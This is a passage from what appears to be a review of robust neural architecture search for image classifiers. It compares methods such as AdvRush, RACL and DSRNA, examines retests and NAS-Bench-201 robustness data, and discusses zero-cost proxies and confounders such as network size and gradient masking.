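| DSRNA | standard | clean loss and a certified bound or Jacobian norm | Jacobian regularisation |
| RobNet | adversarial (supernet, then each candidate briefly) | accuracy under attack | adversarial |
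| RNAS | adversarial (supernet) | clean and adversarial loss, with a limit on feature distortion | adversarial |
| Wsr-NAS | adversarial (supernet) | clean loss and adversarial loss at several budgets | adversarial |
| Multi-attack evolution | adversarial (each candidate separately) | clean error and error under a randomly chosen attack | adversarial |

DSRNA is the exception in the last column. Jacobian regularisation trains on clean images and penalises the network when small pixel changes have a large effect on its outputs.

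### Curvature of the loss: AdvRush

AdvRush looks for architectures whose loss changes smoothly around each image. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δᵀ∇ₓL(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values. It describes how fast the gradient itself changes as the image changes. The last term can be at most ½ λ_max ‖δ‖², where λ_max is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and ‖δ‖ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. AdvRush penalises large eigenvalues, as Gambella and colleagues summarise it, so its objective has the form

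minimise over α: L_val(w*(α), α) + γ · (penalty on large eigenvalues of H)

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. For a CIFAR-10 image H has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million, which makes it impractical to compute in full for every image. But two gradients are enough to estimate its effect along a single direction z:

Hz ≈ [∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)] / h, for a small step h

*AdvRush* assumes that the smoothness of a network's loss reflects its intrinsic robustness, regardless of the training method. That would justify searching with standard training, which takes less compute, and leaving adversarial training to the end.

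Low curvature is not enough for robustness. It limits the last term in the expansion but not the middle one, which FGSM exploits. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature, but an attacker can still raise it a lot. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can also shrink the penalty without making the network more robust, because it makes the Hessian vanish on most correctly classified images. The same scaling keeps FGSM and PGD from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

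Mok and colleagues report 55.91% accuracy under FGSM after standard training and 50.04% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. The FGSM figure is weak evidence for the smoothness measure, because FGSM is a weak attack. A cell found by searching for clean accuracy can also reach a similar score. When Qian and colleagues tested several architectures after standard training, AdvRush scored 54.72% under FGSM and P-DARTS, which came from such a search, scored 54.51%.

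### A bound on the Lipschitz constant: RACL

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the loss has Lipschitz constant λ, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most λε. RACL searches for an architecture with a small λ.

Dong and colleagues derive a bound on λ from the parts of the supernet. Average pooling with stride S (the distance between neighbouring windows) has a constant of S^(−0.5), maximum pooling and the skip connection have 1, and zero has 0. The constant of a convolution is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. In RACL's supernet, α weighs the operations on an edge and β weighs the edges into a node. The bound for a network with a chain of cells is

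λ ≤ C · ∏ₖ ∏ⱼ [ Σᵢ βᵢⱼ · Σₒ αᵢⱼₒ λₒ ]

where k runs over cells, j over the nodes in a cell, i over the earlier nodes that feed node j, and o over operations. The constant C covers the loss function and the final classifier.

Suppose a node gives equal weight to a skip connection with a constant of 1 and a convolution with a constant of 3. Its factor is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. A supernet of eight cells with four such nodes each has a bound of 2³² × C, or about 4.3 billion times C. This bound is too loose to guarantee anything about a real image. It may still help to rank architectures, but an architecture with a lower bound does not necessarily have a lower actual constant.

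RACL also treats α and β as uncertain. It draws them from log-normal distributions, which produce only positive values. Products of independent log-normal variables are log-normal too, and sums are approximately so, which makes it possible to approximate the distribution of the whole bound. The search then requires

Pr[bound ≤ λ*] ≥ η

for a chosen limit λ* and confidence η. With η = 0.9, the architecture distribution must keep the bound below the limit in at least 90% of draws. This penalises operations whose weights vary a lot as well as those with a high average contribution.

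In the ablation by Dong and colleagues, searching with the probability constraint produced a network with 53.29% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 48.12% for the plain bound. Making the probability constraint ten times as strong lowered clean accuracy from 83.89% to 78.71% and robust accuracy to 51.23%. Making it a tenth as strong raised clean accuracy to 85.24% but lowered robust accuracy to 45.54%.

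The bound is an imperfect guide to the final network's robustness for two reasons. Its spectral norms come from the supernet's weights, which the researchers discard before training the chosen architecture from scratch. It also measures perturbations by Euclidean length, while the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Over 3,072 values, such a perturbation can have a length of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, so a small L-infinity budget can allow a perturbation that isn't small in Euclidean length.

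### Certified bounds and Jacobian norms: DSRNA

Hosseini and colleagues searched with two measures of robustness. One is a certified lower bound, a perturbation size below which no attack can change the prediction on a given image. To compute it, the program finds two linear functions for each operation, one always below its output and one always above it, then multiplies them by the operation's architecture weight and chains them through the network. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation of that size can change the prediction.

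The other measure is cheaper. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of the network's K outputs with respect to the pixel values, with one row Jₖ per output. A small perturbation changes output k by roughly Jₖ · δ. Under an L-infinity budget ε, this change is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in the row. If those values average 0.001 over the 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 can change the output by about 0.096. Averaging over N images and K outputs gives the robustness measure

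R = −(ε/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ ‖Jₖ(xᵢ)‖₁

and the search solves

minimise over α: L_val(w*(α), α) − γR

with γ = 0.01. The weights w*(α) minimise the ordinary training loss. The Jacobian, unlike the certified bound, describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, so it can miss a sharp change in the outputs farther out but still within the budget. It also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing every score by 100 makes the measure look 100 times better without changing any prediction, and only the loss term discourages this.

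The search on CIFAR-10 took 4 GPU days with the certified version and 0.4 with the Jacobian version. The network found by the certified version had an average certified bound of 0.0049, compared with 0.0040 for the best competing architecture. On the 0–255 pixel scale, 0.0049 is about 1.2, while attacks are usually allowed changes of up to 8, so the certificate does not cover most of the usual attack range.

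Hosseini and colleagues report much higher robust accuracy for their DSRNA networks, 59.1% to 59.8% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of about 97.5% and no adversarial training. They trained two other architectures, SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV, with the same Jacobian regularisation, and these scored 55.0% and 55.3%. Both came from searches that perturb the architecture weights rather than the images. The DSRNA cells scored about four points higher, so most of their robust accuracy was due to the final training.

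DSRNA's combination of 97.5% clean accuracy and 59% robust accuracy is very different from the results in later comparisons, where nearly all the adversarially trained networks have a clean accuracy between 80% and 87% and a robust accuracy below 59%. Those comparisons trained the DSRNA cells adversarially, so they test whether the cells are better than others but don't directly test this result.

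### Searches that attack during scoring

ABanditNAS narrows the space as it goes. Ou and colleagues describe it as an anti-bandit algorithm that gradually abandons operations unlikely to make the network robust. In a bandit problem, a program must repeatedly choose among options whose average reward it can learn only by trying them. A common rule gives each option an optimistic score,

m + √(2 ln N / n)

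where m is its average reward so far, n the number of times the program has tried it and N the total number of trials. The square root is large for options with few trials. An ordinary bandit algorithm tries the option with the highest score. An algorithm that eliminates options can instead drop the one with the lowest, because it looks poor even on an optimistic estimate. With eight operations on each of 14 edges, dropping one per edge reduces the number of combinations by a factor of about 6.5. The result depends entirely on the reward. If this is accuracy under a weak attack, the search may discard operations that would help against a strong one.

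In RNAS, Qian and colleagues compare the values in each output channel of a cell on clean and attacked images. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. They average it over channels and cells and require the result to stay below a limit H. In each pass through the data, the program first adjusts the architecture without the limit, then moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the limit.

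Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the search dataset, rose steadily as the limit tightened. When Qian and colleagues trained the same cells on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, tightening the limit raised robust accuracy at first and then sharply reduced it. A cell can become too specialised for the search dataset, even when researchers retrain all its weights on another dataset.

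Wsr-NAS addresses a different kind of specialisation. A cell that does well at a budget of 8/255 may do badly at larger ones. The search of Cheng and colleagues minimises

a · L_clean + b · Σᵢ bᵢ · L(εᵢ), where a + b = 1 and the bᵢ add up to 1

over several budgets εᵢ. By default a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. Running PGD at every budget would take a lot of computation, so Wsr-NAS runs it at three and trains a small network to estimate the perturbations for the others. A second small network predicts the losses from the architecture weights. With six budgets, this reduced the search time from 5.2 to 3.6 GPU days. The estimated perturbations are somewhat weaker than real ones. On seven test networks, genuine attacks lowered average accuracy from 73.0% to 38.7% and estimated ones to 43.6%.

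To isolate the effect of using several budgets, Cheng and colleagues also ran the search without these shortcuts. Using six budgets instead of one raised robust accuracy from 21.7% to 22.9%, averaged over test budgets of 0.03, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.25. The largest of these lets each pixel value change by up to 64 levels. At 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the gain was half a percentage point.

Liu and Jin vary the type of attack rather than its strength. Their evolutionary search draws one of five for each candidate: FGSM, FGSM from a random starting point, PGD, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), and a black-box attack that computes its perturbations on another network. Error rates under different attacks aren't comparable, so the search standardises them:

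f₂ = (error under attack i − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the error rates of 18 hand-made networks under attack i. If those networks misclassify 60% of images on average with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate that misclassifies 56% scores −1. The other objective, f₁, is the error rate on clean images. The search keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives. Over many generations, it tests the surviving designs against a mixture of attacks.

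The program trained 30 candidates in each of 50 generations, or 1,500 in total. To limit computation, Liu and Jin trained each candidate with single-step adversarial training for 15 passes over 10,000 images. Each candidate's score is noisy because the training is short, the validation set has only 2,000 images, and the attack depends on chance.

### Retests under the same training

Papers that introduce a search method usually report that it beats earlier ones. A comparison is fairer when all the published cells are trained and attacked in the same way. Ou and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, with 200 passes of adversarial training using seven-step PGD. Qian and colleagues included the same five architectures in their comparison, but trained for 600 passes. In the table, computation is the number of arithmetic operations per image (FLOPs), and the last two columns give robust accuracy under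 AutoAttack.

| Architecture | Goal of the search | Parameters | Computation | Ou and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | clean accuracy | 3.3 million | 547 million | 46.79% | 39.98% |
| P-DARTS | clean accuracy | 3.4 million | 551 million | 48.52% | 37.22% |
| RACL | robustness | 3.6 million | 569 million | 48.59% | 47.64% |
| AdvRush | robustness | 4.2 million | 669 million | 49.28% | 48.29% |
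| DSRNA | robustness | 2.0 million | 336 million | 44.87% | 48.85% |

The parameter and computation figures are for the networks Ou and colleagues tested. P-DARTS is a version of DARTS that deepens the network as the search proceeds.

According to Ou and colleagues, robust search improved robust accuracy very little. RACL beat P-DARTS by 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 test images, and its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. AdvRush beat P-DARTS by 0.76 points. DSRNA did worse than both of the architectures from clean searches. Those two architectures differed by 1.73 points, more than twice AdvRush's lead over P-DARTS. The choice of test images alone gives each robust accuracy a standard error of about half a point.

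In the table of Qian and colleagues, by contrast, every robust search beats DARTS and P-DARTS by at least 7 points. The two tables give nearly the same figures for RACL, AdvRush and the hand-designed ResNet-18 (43.22% and 43.43%). They differ mostly on the cells found by clean searches, with a gap of more than 11 points in the robust accuracy of P-DARTS.

There are reasons to doubt the lower figures. For DARTS and PC-DARTS, another clean search, Qian and colleagues report the same accuracies as Dong and colleagues, to the second decimal place, on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD-20. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the figures were probably copied. The accuracy of PC-DARTS is also higher under PGD with 100 steps (42.50%) than with 20 (41.92%), which would be odd if both came from the same trained network. Copying doesn't explain the result for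 P-DARTS, which Dong and colleagues did not test. The longer training may have hurt P-DARTS, since adversarial training can overfit, but RACL and AdvRush lost only about a point.

In a third comparison, Cheng and colleagues retrained several published cells with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and altered images. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, AdvRush had a robust accuracy of 48.2%, and RACL and DARTS each had 46.9%. NASNet, the cell that Zoph and colleagues had found in a search for clean accuracy, had 49.1%. These differences are small, like those that Ou and colleagues found.

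The robust accuracy reported for the same architecture often differs between laboratories by more than the claimed gains. DARTS scored 44.91% under PGD-20 in the paper that introduced RACL and 50.45% in the retest by Ou and colleagues. In the retest, RACL's lead over DARTS shrank from 4.4 to 1.7 points. Much of the apparent benefit of a robust search can therefore come from a less well-trained baseline.

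### ABanditNAS under stronger attacks

The retest by Ou and colleagues also included a network from ABanditNAS, whose rank depends almost entirely on the attack.

| Attack | ABanditNAS | AdvRush |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.64% | 85.59% |
| FGSM | 81.31% | 59.98% |
| PGD-20 | 50.51% | 52.76% |
| PGD with 100 steps | 45.73% | 52.55% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy loss | 29.31% | 51.73% |
| Full AutoAttack | 16.03% | 49.28% |

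ABanditNAS has the highest robust accuracy under FGSM, by more than 21 points. Under PGD-20 it does about as well as DARTS, and under AutoAttack it is by far the worst network in the comparison. Its accuracy drops 34.5 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, compared with 3.5 for AdvRush, so a comparison that stopped at PGD-20 would have missed this weakness.

The large drop in accuracy between FGSM and the stronger attacks suggests gradient masking, as do the black-box results of Ou and colleagues. Adversarial examples computed on AdvRush lowered the accuracy of ABanditNAS to 68.83%, while FGSM, which used ABanditNAS's own gradients, lowered it only to 81.31%. Examples computed on ABanditNAS also transferred poorly, leaving AdvRush with an accuracy of 77.58%, compared with 64.65% for examples computed on the network found by Ou and colleagues.

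The final adversarial training did not correct this, even with seven-step PGD. If the network's gradients become uninformative during training, PGD finds only weak adversarial examples, so the training loss falls and the network appears robust. The same could happen during a search, but the program would then copy the responsible operations into every cell of the final network.

FGSM results are also misleading for RACL after standard training. In robust search papers, results from only FGSM or few-step PGD therefore can't establish that one cell is more robust than another.

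### Size, search noise and missing controls

Even when two searched networks are trained identically and tested with a strong attack, one may be more robust because its search objective led to a better cell or because the search was lucky. It may also be larger, or do more computation with the same number of parameters.

In Ou and colleagues' column of the retest table, the five architectures rank in the same order by AutoAttack accuracy as by parameters and by computation. AdvRush, the most robust, has 24% more parameters than P-DARTS and needs 21% more computation. DSRNA, the least robust, needs 39% less computation than P-DARTS. Size could explain the whole ranking without any contribution from the objectives. It isn't the only factor, though, since RobNet-free is larger than all five and had a robust accuracy of 48.56%. Ou and colleagues conclude that both parameters and computation affect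 robustness.

The result for DSRNA is particularly hard to interpret. Ou and colleagues tested a version with 2.0 million parameters, whereas Hosseini and colleagues and Qian and colleagues list 3.5 million. The larger version scored about four points higher in Qian and colleagues' table.

Researchers can reduce differences in size between networks by stacking more copies of a small cell or giving the cells more channels. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes adjusting AdvRush and RACL networks in this way to make them comparable in complexity before training. Networks with the same number of parameters can still differ in depth or computation.

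Training settings are another confounder. Cheng and colleagues tuned them separately for RACL, AdvRush and their own networks to trade clean accuracy against average robustness. Two of their networks, WsrNet-Basic and WsrNet-Robust, have the same architecture and differ only in these settings, yet their average robust accuracies differed by 3.1 points (24.8% and 27.9%). That is more than the 1.4 points between the lower-scoring WsrNet network and RACL, which has a different architecture and scored 23.4%.

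Searches need to be repeated because starting from different random weights can produce a different cell, and a single published cell doesn't show whether it is typical. Ou and colleagues repeated their search four times to see which operations it preferred, but their retest of earlier methods gives one figure for each, without error bars. Hosseini and colleagues report averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.05 points under AutoAttack. These deviations are smaller than the variation of about 0.1 points in clean accuracy that Wan and colleagues found between ordinary training runs, so they probably understate how much results would vary between independent searches.

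The most informative control changes only the search objective. Liu and Jin came closest to this. They ran their evolutionary search in the same space with three objectives: clean accuracy plus robustness to five attacks, clean accuracy plus robustness to FGSM, and clean accuracy alone. They then trained all the selected networks adversarially for 30 epochs.

| Goal of the search | Networks | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
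|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and five attacks | 4 per dataset | 36.21–39.71% | 15.49–16.40% |
| Clean accuracy and FGSM | 3 and 2 | 37.33–37.90% | 14.69–15.05% |
| Clean accuracy only | 1 per dataset | 36.97% | 14.67% |

On CIFAR-10, the best of the four networks from the five-attack search beat the one from the clean search by 2.7 points, but the worst trailed the clean search's network by 0.8. On CIFAR-100, all four beat the clean search's network, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. This is better evidence for robust objectives than the comparisons between published methods, since the search procedure was the same. But the clean search contributed only one network per dataset, so comparing it with the best of four favours the five-attack search. The attack was seven-step PGD, which can't rule out gradient masking.

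The basic iterative method, one of the five attacks, may also have been weaker than intended. Liu and Jin list the same budget, step size and number of steps for it as for PGD, yet their networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 74% under the basic iterative method and 38% under PGD. PGD's random starting point is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If the implementation was at fault, the search sometimes rewarded candidates for withstanding a weak attack.

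Another control would be to draw random cells from the same space, enlarge them to the same size and train them in the same way. Wan and colleagues showed that random cells drawn under two simple rules match the published ones in clean accuracy. The three retests of robust searches list no randomly drawn DARTS cells. RobNet-free is the closest substitute, because Guo and colleagues selected it by scoring randomly sampled networks from a freer space. In the retest by Ou and colleagues, its AutoAttack accuracy differs from RACL's by three test images.

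More recent surveys don't settle the ranking either, because they collect figures from papers that used different training methods. Gambella and colleagues list 55.32% accuracy for RACL and 52.80% for AdvRush under 100-step PGD. When Ou and colleagues retested both with the same training, RACL scored 51.72% and AdvRush 52.55%.

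## Every network in one small space, with and without adversarial training

A search gives results only for the networks it tried, so when the best of them is mediocre, nobody can tell whether the search missed a better network or the space contained none. NAS-Bench-201 is small enough to test completely, and two groups of researchers have tested all 6,466 of its distinct networks. Jung and colleagues attacked the networks after standard training, while Wu and colleagues first trained them adversarially. The survey by Gambella and colleagues describes the adversarially trained collection as a common evaluation framework for future work.

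### The networks after standard training

Dong and Yang had already published the weights of every network after 200 passes of standard training on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-by-16-pixel images. Jung and colleagues loaded these 19,398 trained networks and attacked each with FGSM, 40-step PGD, Square Attack and APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. The budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255, plus one FGSM run at 255/255, for a total of 32 combinations of attack and budget.

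Their best-known result compares 408 cells that each have exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolution. The cells differ only in where the two convolutions sit and which operations are on the other four edges. All edges in a cell have the same number of channels and the same resolution, so the 408 networks have the same number of parameters and need nearly the same amount of computation. Yet their mean robust accuracy over all the attacks on CIFAR-10 ranged from 20% to 41%. Size can't explain this difference, although it could explain the whole ranking of five searched networks in the retest by Ou and colleagues.

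The 41% mean partly measures clean accuracy, so it does not show how well the networks resist attacks at the usual budget. A quarter of the 32 combinations use a budget of 0.5/255 or less, which is below the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and a network keeps much of its clean accuracy under such attacks. Some of the 408 networks may therefore score higher only because they classify unaltered images better.

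None of the best 20 of the 408 cells has a convolution on edge 0 → 2 or on edge 0 → 3, which directly connects the cell's input to its output, and none has a skip connection or a zero on edge 0 → 1. Most stack their two convolutions, with one on 0 → 1 and the other on 1 → 2 or 1 → 3. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking improves robustness and that a single convolution between input and output makes the network more sensitive. Stacking also doubles the longest chain of convolutions through the fifteen cells, from 15 to 30, so the benefit may come from depth. A skip connection on 0 → 3 did no apparent harm as long as the cell also contained stacked convolutions.

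Networks with more parameters were generally more robust across the whole space, but there were exceptions. Jung and colleagues changed one operation at a time in the network with the highest clean accuracy. Replacing its 3×3 convolution on edge 1 → 2 with average pooling removed parameters but raised its mean robust accuracy, and it lowered its clean accuracy.

### The same networks after adversarial training

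Wu and colleagues adversarially trained each network for 50 epochs. They then measured its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under FGSM and PGD-20, each at perturbation budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Architecture still mattered a lot. Wu and colleagues describe accuracies of 40% to 70% under FGSM on CIFAR-10. This range must be for the smaller perturbation budget, 3/255, because the most robust network scored 69.8% there and only 53.7% at 8/255. A few networks fell well below the range.

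The training method mattered even more. Averaged over FGSM and PGD at both budgets, the best adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 60%, and the best network with standard training had about 30%. Even a very sparse cell with adversarial training beat the best cell without it. Among the cells in which four of the six edges carry the zero operation, the most robust scored 45.6% under FGSM and 45.3% under PGD at 3/255, and 31.9% under PGD at 8/255. FGSM is weaker than PGD, so the cell's average over the four attacks must be at least about 39%.

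The ten most robust cells are similar. Most of their edges usually have a 3×3 convolution, but on the fourth edge (0 → 3 in the usual numbering) a skip connection does best. A cell with a skip connection on that edge and 3×3 convolutions on all the others is a small residual network. It has 45 of the 54 units of convolution weights that a cell can contain, counting nine for each 3×3 convolution and one for each 1×1.

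These cells differ noticeably from the top ten after standard training, but in both datasets the strongest cells avoid a lone convolution between input and output. The results for edge 0 → 2 may differ because Jung and colleagues restricted their analysis to two convolutions per cell. A cell with only two convolutions may do better when they are stacked, while a cell with five can also have one on 0 → 2.

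Wu and colleagues also looked at the most robust cell for each number of zero edges:

| Zero edges | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

Removing a third of the edges lowers accuracy by little more than one point if the remaining edges are well chosen. Five networks were also tested for gradient masking. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM on all five, and accuracy fell to zero as the attack budget grew, as expected without masking. Only the network with four zero edges showed a warning sign. At a budget of 3/255, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered its accuracy to 44.3%, slightly below the 45.3% under PGD, which does.

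### How much the search target matters

Because both tables are complete, a researcher can run a search by lookup and compare its result with the best network in the space. Wu and colleagues ran three search strategies 100 times each, with 150 candidates per run, and changed only which accuracy the search tried to maximise. The figures below are the average accuracies of the resulting networks under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Regularised evolution is an evolutionary search that removes the oldest members of the population.

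| Strategy | Search on clean accuracy | Search on FGSM accuracy | Search on PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 47.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Regularised evolution | 47.6% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Local search | 47.8% | 48.1% | 48.1% |

The most robust network in the space scores 48.2%. Local search comes within 0.4 points of that without attacking any candidates during scoring. Searching on PGD accuracy instead recovers 0.3 of those points, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images. Switching from random to local search improves the result more than switching targets does. Even random search does well. The best of 150 random draws from 6,466 networks should rank about 43rd on average, so a few dozen networks lie within roughly a point of the optimum.

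This is because the networks rank in almost the same order by clean accuracy as by robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. After adversarial training, the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD was 0.985.

A search outside the table would still have to train each candidate adversarially, because the clean accuracies in this experiment come from adversarially trained networks. It could skip only the attack on the test images.

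The target matters far more after standard training. Jung and colleagues ran local search and three other strategies with up to 300 candidates, either on clean accuracy or on accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. Local search gave these averages on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255 for every attack:

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
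| Search on FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |
| Best value in the space | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |

Searching on FGSM accuracy gained five points under FGSM and seven under PGD, but nothing under Square Attack. The search found almost the best possible network against FGSM, but this network was 31 points below the best under APGD, a stronger attack, and so missed most of the robustness available. Each value in the last row may belong to a different network, so the one that scores 54.02% under APGD may not have a high clean accuracy.

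### Predicting robustness without full training

A complete table can also be used to test measures of robustness that take little compute. DSRNA uses the size of the Jacobian and AdvRush the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, both on the assumption that smaller values mean greater robustness. Jung and colleagues computed both measures for every network, before and after standard training, using ten batches of 256 images. Both ranked the networks well for FGSM and for the other attacks at small budgets. The rankings became less accurate at larger budgets, most of all under APGD, as one would expect from derivatives taken at the original image.

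Many other measures, called zero-cost proxies, score a network before it is trained, usually from one batch of images in one forward and one backward pass. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) collected 15 of these scores for every network in NAS-Bench-201. They used the scores to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the accuracies that Jung and colleagues had measured, training on 80% of the networks and testing on the rest. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. All attacks have a budget of 1/255.

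| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Clean accuracy is the easiest to predict on all three datasets. With only the most useful proxy, R² on CIFAR-10 was 0.84 for clean accuracy, 0.41 for FGSM and −0.31 for PGD, which is worse than guessing the average. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that one proxy is enough to predict clean accuracy but that predicting robustness takes several. ImageNet16-120 is an exception, since a single proxy reached an R² of 0.61 for clean accuracy and 0.64 for APGD. The forest was trained on the measured accuracies of about 5,170 networks, so using it in a new space would require measuring networks there first.

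Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023), in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, offer a reason why proxies for clean accuracy might fail. One of them, NASWOT, gives higher scores to untrained networks that respond very differently to different images, whereas a robust network should respond in much the same way to an image and an altered version of it. Their own proxy, CRoZe, makes a copy of the untrained network, shifts the copy's weights in the direction that raises the loss, and uses FGSM on this copy to alter a batch of images. The original network then processes the clean images, and the copy processes the altered ones. CRoZe scores how similar the two networks are in their features, gradients, and their weights after one training step.

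The supposed conflict between the two goals hardly appears in adversarially trained networks. Wu and colleagues looked up the network that NASWOT selects and found that it had an accuracy of 47.1% under PGD at 8/255. Among three methods based on the neural tangent kernel, KNAS reached 47.2%, EigenNAS 47.1% and NASI only 37.9%. NASWOT, KNAS and EigenNAS matched a random search over 150 adversarially trained candidates.

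The gradient-based searches did far worse than random search. AdvRush selected a network with 33.0% and DARTS selected one with 21.3%. The weakness seems to lie in the DARTS procedure, which both methods use, and probably not in the curvature penalty that AdvRush adds to it, since AdvRush improves on DARTS by almost 12 points.

Newer proxies are designed to predict accuracy after adversarial training. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, multiply an estimate of the loss's curvature by a term that depends on the neural tangent kernel of the untrained network, which requires no adversarial examples. They scored 1,000 random cells from the DARTS space in about 25 minutes on one GPU and adversarially trained the best-scoring one. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.97%, compared with 48.59% for RACL. They did not include the obvious control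 of training a few randomly chosen cells from the 1,000 in the same way. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRNAS*, propose another training-free score, based on a theory of linear activation.

One step in Feng and colleagues' derivation fits poorly with the NAS-Bench-201 results. They observed that their kernel term rises with clean accuracy and falls with robust accuracy, and they attribute this to competition between the two. There is almost no such competition in Wu and colleagues' data. If two rankings have a correlation of 0.985, a score that correlates positively with one and negatively with the other can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.985²) ≈ 0.17 in magnitude with either. Such a score would be nearly useless for predicting either accuracy in that space. It may work better among DARTS cells, where clean and robust accuracy might be less closely linked.

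### Whether adversarial training conceals the architecture's contribution

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, object to adversarial training during a search because it "conceals the architecture's contribution to robustness". When every candidate receives the same powerful defence, its robust accuracy reflects both the defence and the architecture, and researchers cannot easily separate the two effects. They raise the same objection to experiments that vary the design of adversarially trained networks. They use standard training instead, so that any robustness must come from the architecture.

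Wu and colleagues tested the same 6,466 architectures as Jung and colleagues, so comparing their results can show whether the networks rank in the same order with and without adversarial training. The table gives the rank correlation between several accuracies on CIFAR-10 and accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Accuracy used to rank the networks | Correlation |
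|---|---|
| FGSM, adversarial training | 0.998 |
| Clean, adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean, standard training | 0.970 |
| FGSM, standard training | 0.937 |
| PGD, standard training | 0.382 |

The last figure seems to support Valentim and colleagues. The networks' ranking under a strong attack changes almost completely after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that an architecture that looks robust in the dataset of Jung and colleagues may not be robust after adversarial training. But it is odd that accuracy under a strong attack predicts so much less than accuracy under a weak one, and less than accuracy without an attack.

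Scores near zero are part of the explanation. Feng and colleagues point out that the accuracy of networks without adversarial training can drop almost to zero under strong attacks, and that such data carry little information. If one network classifies 10 of the 10,000 attacked images correctly and another 14, a different set of test images could easily reverse their order. If thousands of networks score in this range, their ranking is largely chance. Valentim and colleagues scored their candidates with FGSM for the same reason, because stronger attacks would probably have pushed the whole population close to zero and left the search no basis for selection.

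Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness at small budgets, where scores are well above zero. At 1/255, the search on clean accuracy ended at 18.74% under APGD, while another network in the space reached 54.02%. Architectures do differ in robustness after standard training, and most of these differences have little to do with clean accuracy. However, the differences may not hold across datasets. Jung and colleagues found that rankings under FGSM partly agreed between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, while rankings under the other attacks had correlations close to zero or negative. After adversarial training, the rankings on the three datasets were similar.

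The two groups also used different versions of PGD. Jung and colleagues' version, according to their formula, pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This is harder than reaching any wrong class, and it may be why PGD was so much weaker than APGD in their results. Repeating the comparison with APGD at 1/255 would show how much of the low correlation comes from scores near zero and how much from a real change in the order of the networks.

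The high correlation for FGSM has a different cause. After standard training, the ranking under FGSM has a correlation of 0.891 with the ranking by clean accuracy, so FGSM could predict robustness well just because it follows clean accuracy. A partial correlation tests this by asking what FGSM adds once clean accuracy is known:

(0.937 − 0.970 × 0.891) / √[(1 − 0.970²)(1 − 0.891²)] ≈ 0.66

If accuracy under FGSM only followed clean accuracy, the result would be close to zero, so FGSM accuracy after standard training contains some information of its own about robustness after adversarial training. The same calculation gives about 0.30 for PGD. But clean accuracy alone accounts for about 94% of the variation in rank (0.970²), so FGSM accuracy can add little. Part of the 0.66 may also come from noise. If clean and FGSM accuracy are both imperfect measurements of how well an architecture learns,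 combining them will improve the prediction even if neither measures anything specific to robustness.

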